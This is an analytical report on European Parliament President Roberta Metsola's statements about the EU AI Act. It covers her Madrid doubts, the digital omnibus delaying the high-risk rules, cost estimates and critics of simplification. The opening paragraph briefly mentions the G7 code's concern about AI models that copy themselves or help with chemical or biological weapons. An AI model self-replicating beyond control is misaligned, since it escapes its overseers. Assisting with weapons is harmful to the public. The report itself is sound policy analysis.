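Of the texts that carry her name, the Verona declaration comes closest to the subject. In it, she and the other Speakers recognised the importance of the voluntary code of conduct that G7 governments agreed in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. Under that code, developers should look for risks such as models that copy themselves or help with chemical or biological weapons. The Speakers mentioned neither risk. No statement by Metsola herself on loss of control, catastrophic misuse or the pace of frontier AI has been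 found, though she may have views on them that she has expressed elsewhere or kept private.

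## Does she think Europe has regulated AI too much?

Metsola has said only that Europe may have regulated AI too much. She expressed this doubt most strongly on 31 October 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force, when she told a banking conference in Madrid that the "jury's still out on whether we found this balance" (Schickler). Since then she has supported cutting EU rules in general, including some in the AI Act, but in the speeches found for this report she never names a duty in the Act that she would drop.

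### The Madrid remarks

Metsola said in Madrid that AI is "still essentially growing" and will "take over a big chunk of our lives", so she wondered whether anyone could regulate it at all. She also questioned the value of Europe having "the first ever piece of legislation", because she was concerned that it might "stifle innovation and creativity". If it did, she said, "we are restricting ourselves", presumably because companies elsewhere would not face the same limits.

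Nearly all of these remarks are about what would happen if the law held back innovation, and she did not claim that it had. The law could hardly have had much effect by then, since even its bans did not apply until February 2025.

She also told the bankers that "we need to stop and take stock". She was calling for a pause in the EU's packed legislative agenda as a whole, and did not ask for a delay to the AI Act.

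In the Geneva speech fifteen days earlier, her cabinet had written that the Act "strikes the right balance" (European Parliament), a view she would soon question.

Her audiences explain part of the difference. Bankers like to hear doubts about regulation. In Geneva, the EU was asking other countries to agree on common standards for AI, and doubts about its own law would not have helped. But she could have pleased the bankers without mentioning the Act, because she also complained about restrictions on cross-border loans and differences in fund taxes, which mattered more to them.

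It is also possible that Metsola changed her mind, though nothing happened to the Act in those 15 days that would explain it. But the politics around it were changing. That October, EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and in November they demanded a "simplification revolution", according to a Council announcement that the EU's diplomatic service republished as *Artificial Intelligence*. If Metsola did become more sceptical in 2024, she probably did so over months.

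The most convincing explanation is that the Geneva text gave the Parliament's position and the Madrid remarks were her own. In Madrid she questioned a law she had promised to promote, so those remarks are better evidence of what she thinks. Her party may still have influenced them, because others in the EPP, such as Axel Voss, had voiced similar doubts before her.

### Can anyone regulate a technology that is still growing?

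Dragoş Tudorache said at the June 2023 press conference that MEPs were regulating the uses of AI, not the technology itself. He added that the law created no unnecessary barriers for business, because only high-risk applications would have to comply (IR Impact).

If he was right, it matters much less that AI keeps changing. A bank's software can treat a loan applicant unfairly whether it runs on a simple formula or the latest neural network, so a duty to test it for bias makes sense either way. Metsola's premise that AI will take over a large part of people's lives also supports the opposite conclusion to the one she hinted at, because it gives governments more reason to regulate AI.

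Tudorache's case is weaker for general-purpose models. Marcelin (2026) explains in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, written for the Parliament's research service, that the final Act regulates these models according to their capabilities. Their developers therefore have duties before anyone has decided how to use the model. The Act presumes that a model needs the strictest rules if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold, but any such number soon becomes outdated, so Metsola's doubt is well founded here. Tudorache's description was already incomplete when he gave it, because the position MEPs had adopted that day included duties for developers of generative AI.

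The heaviest duties fall only on high-risk systems, but the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks those duties are excessive. This complaint is more practical than Metsola's and easier to address, because legislators can lighten a duty without deciding whether AI is too young to regulate.

Her worry that Europe is "restricting" itself needs some qualification as well, because an American company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has the same duties there as a European one. The European company is still at some disadvantage, since it usually finds its first customers at home and must comply from the start, while an American start-up can grow large before entering the European market.

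### What has the Act cost?

Nobody has measured the cost of compliance well. When the Commission proposed the Act, it put the maximum cost to a company at €10,000, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), another briefing for the Parliament. In November 2025 the Commission accepted that several of its original estimates might be too low. The study that estimated €300,000 for a company of 50 people gave a figure 30 times the Commission's maximum, so the two probably counted different things.

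The Commission also estimated that its proposed changes to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million. These sums are small for an economy the size of the EU's, and they can't explain why Europe trails the United States in AI. But they cover only administrative costs and leave out the products that companies never build because they fear the law, which is the damage Metsola had in mind in Madrid.

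Researchers disagree about that damage. Niestadt cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some of the Act's transparency requirements may affect innovation, and who want legislators to define their terms. Karin Väyrynen and colleagues argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers", and that public trust and legal clarity could make companies more confident. Neither group could observe companies complying with the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply.

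Uncertainty has probably done more harm so far than the rules. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards showing companies how to comply with the high-risk rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, as Marcelin reports.

In June 2026 Metsola told EU leaders that the number of people working in Europe's tech sector had grown by 60% in a decade and that venture capital in the EU had quadrupled (Metsola, in *Metsola to EU leaders*). These figures make it harder to believe that European regulation in general has stopped the sector from growing. They do not show that the Act is harmless, because most of the growth came before it.

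### Simplification and the digital omnibus

In 2025 Metsola began pressing for simpler EU laws at successive summits. "There can be no half measures," she told the leaders in March, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *We need to think bigger and act faster*. In May she called for a Europe where "bureaucracy is cut drastically", in a speech her press service summarised as a call for less regulation and more innovation (European Parliament's *Metsola calls to “re-launch Europe as a global power”*). In June she wanted to "go beyond cosmetic changes" and give companies predictability (Metsola, in *Peace may be difficult, but it is not impossible*). In October she promised that simplification would bring "more jobs, more stability and ultimately, more security" (European Parliament's *Metsola to EU leaders*). She was mostly referring to laws on company sustainability reports, farming and carbon,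 and she did not mention the AI Act on any of these occasions.

The digital omnibus added the Act to the list in November 2025. The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, until standards or similar tools were ready, with a final deadline even if they weren't. At first, almost all the political groups in Parliament warned that the digital proposals might dilute protections in favour of "Big Tech", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*.

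Metsola was keener. In February 2026 she told the leaders that committee work on the digital rules was "moving fast" (Tuida News' *We have a narrow window to deliver for Europe and we must* (2026)). On 19 March she announced that MEPs would adopt their position on "simplifying AI rules" the following week. She also warned against falling back on "what is comfortable", and said this applied to "simplification on all levels" (Metsola (2026), in *‘We must be an economic force to speak language of power’*). Her office required her to report the Parliament's timetable, but she added the encouragement herself, before the vote.

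MEPs adopted the position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament). They asked for fixed dates, in line with Metsola's call for predictability. The final vote on 16 June drew less support, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and the Council approved the law on 29 June.

According to the European Parliament, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products as a safety component. Machinery only has to meet its own safety law. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. Some concessions for small companies now extend to slightly larger ones. But the simplification also added a new rule, the ban on sexual deepfakes, which covers child sexual abuse material too.

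The two MEPs who steered the omnibus through the Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Metsola's group, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara of Renew Europe spoke of extending some deadlines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Metsola told EU leaders that month that the institutions had reached a deal on AI rules, but didn't indicate which description she preferred.

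The delay did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU has therefore postponed the rules on uses, which Tudorache's argument supports best, but kept to its schedule for the rules that regulate the technology more directly. If Metsola's main doubt is whether anyone can regulate something that is still growing, the omnibus does little to settle it.

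The omnibus disappointed some who agree that the Act is too heavy. In April, before the deal, the software industry association BSA (2026) blamed the Parliament and the Council for turning a short, disciplined proposal into something that might be little more than "a symbolic gesture". Raposo called the final changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only gained time. On that view, the omnibus does not meet Metsola's June 2025 request for more than cosmetic changes.

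### Florence, Brussels and Rimini

Metsola gave two speeches in early May 2026, around the time negotiators agreed on the omnibus. At the European University Institute in Florence, she said that Europe had to be "clear-eyed" about the risks of AI and that "standards must and will be protected". She then called AI potentially the biggest boost to labour productivity since electricity, without saying whose projection this was, and warned that others would not hesitate if Europe did. "We cannot let fear dictate our pace," she said (Metsola, in *Europe needs a new ambition*). She was talking about how readily Europe embraces innovation and did not take a position on how fast companies should develop frontier AI, though someone who wanted them to slow down would be unlikely to put it this way.

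In Brussels she complained that EU rules had become too many and too complex, but blamed national and regional governments for some of them. She mentioned AI only because of its demand for electricity. The figure she "could not get out of my head", from Letta's report, was that selling services between EU countries carries extra costs equivalent to a 110% tariff (Metsola, in *The answer to a more competitive Europe*). Although a speech on competitiveness and red tape was an obvious place to criticise the AI Act, she talked instead about divided markets, expensive energy and a lack of investment. She seems to regard these as bigger obstacles for European companies.

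Her fullest recent statement on AI came on 26 August 2026 at the Rimini Meeting, an annual Italian political and cultural event with Catholic roots. She said Europe would not be "a mere spectator" in the global AI race: "We can compete. We must compete." She called Europe's perspective "neither American nor Chinese" and said the world needed it (Metsola). Her only explanation of the difference was that technology should serve humanity and that "People must remain the ultimate goal". In the Italian wording, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* carried that day, Europe can give the debate "un'anima", a soul. The official English text has "life", which is weaker and loses the echo of her complaint earlier in the speech that people find Europe "soulless".

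In the same speech, Metsola criticised new EU packaging rules, which had taken effect two weeks earlier, as Euractiv's *Metsola begrüßt Melonis „gesunden Menschenverstand“* notes. She said that they placed "rigid and counterproductive burdens" on smaller companies and were "the exact opposite of what Europe should represent". This is how she talks about a law she thinks the EU got wrong, and she has not talked about the AI Act this way, even in Madrid. Criticising the packaging rules was safe because the Parliament was about to correct them. But it had just revised the AI Act too, and she could have used that to criticise the original.

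### The case against simplification

In March 2026, Metsola told EU leaders that "we can't manage what we don't measure", a principle critics can apply to the AI Act. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment for the changes to the Act because it considered them technical, although MEPs had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal, as Niestadt points out. The EU also postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody could find out whether they were too heavy. The lack of standards is a good reason to delay rules that companies don't know how to follow, but a much weaker reason to remove them.

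Machinery is the clearest example of removal. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. With no record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The two trade unionists object that the Commission has until August 2028 to write safeguards for such systems into machinery law, and that voluntary standards give workers no legal guarantee in the meantime. The Parliament answers that machinery law must ensure an equivalent level of safety. Workers may lose little if the Commission finishes on time, since AI in other products has until the same month to comply, but if it is late, they will wait longer for protection than people who use those products.

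Another dispute was about transparency. The Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register a system in an EU database if they had decided that it was not high-risk because its task was narrow or procedural. Consumer groups, doctors and the EU's data protection authorities objected. Regulators would find it harder to notice when a company had made that decision wrongly if the system was not in the database. Neither the Parliament nor the Council included this change in its summary of the final law, so the critics may have won.

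The delay also affects the danger Metsola has raised most often, because developers of AI systems meant to influence how people vote now have until December 2027 to comply, months after France's presidential election that spring. Metsola said in Florence that standards "must and will be protected", but they will not be legally binding for these systems for another year.
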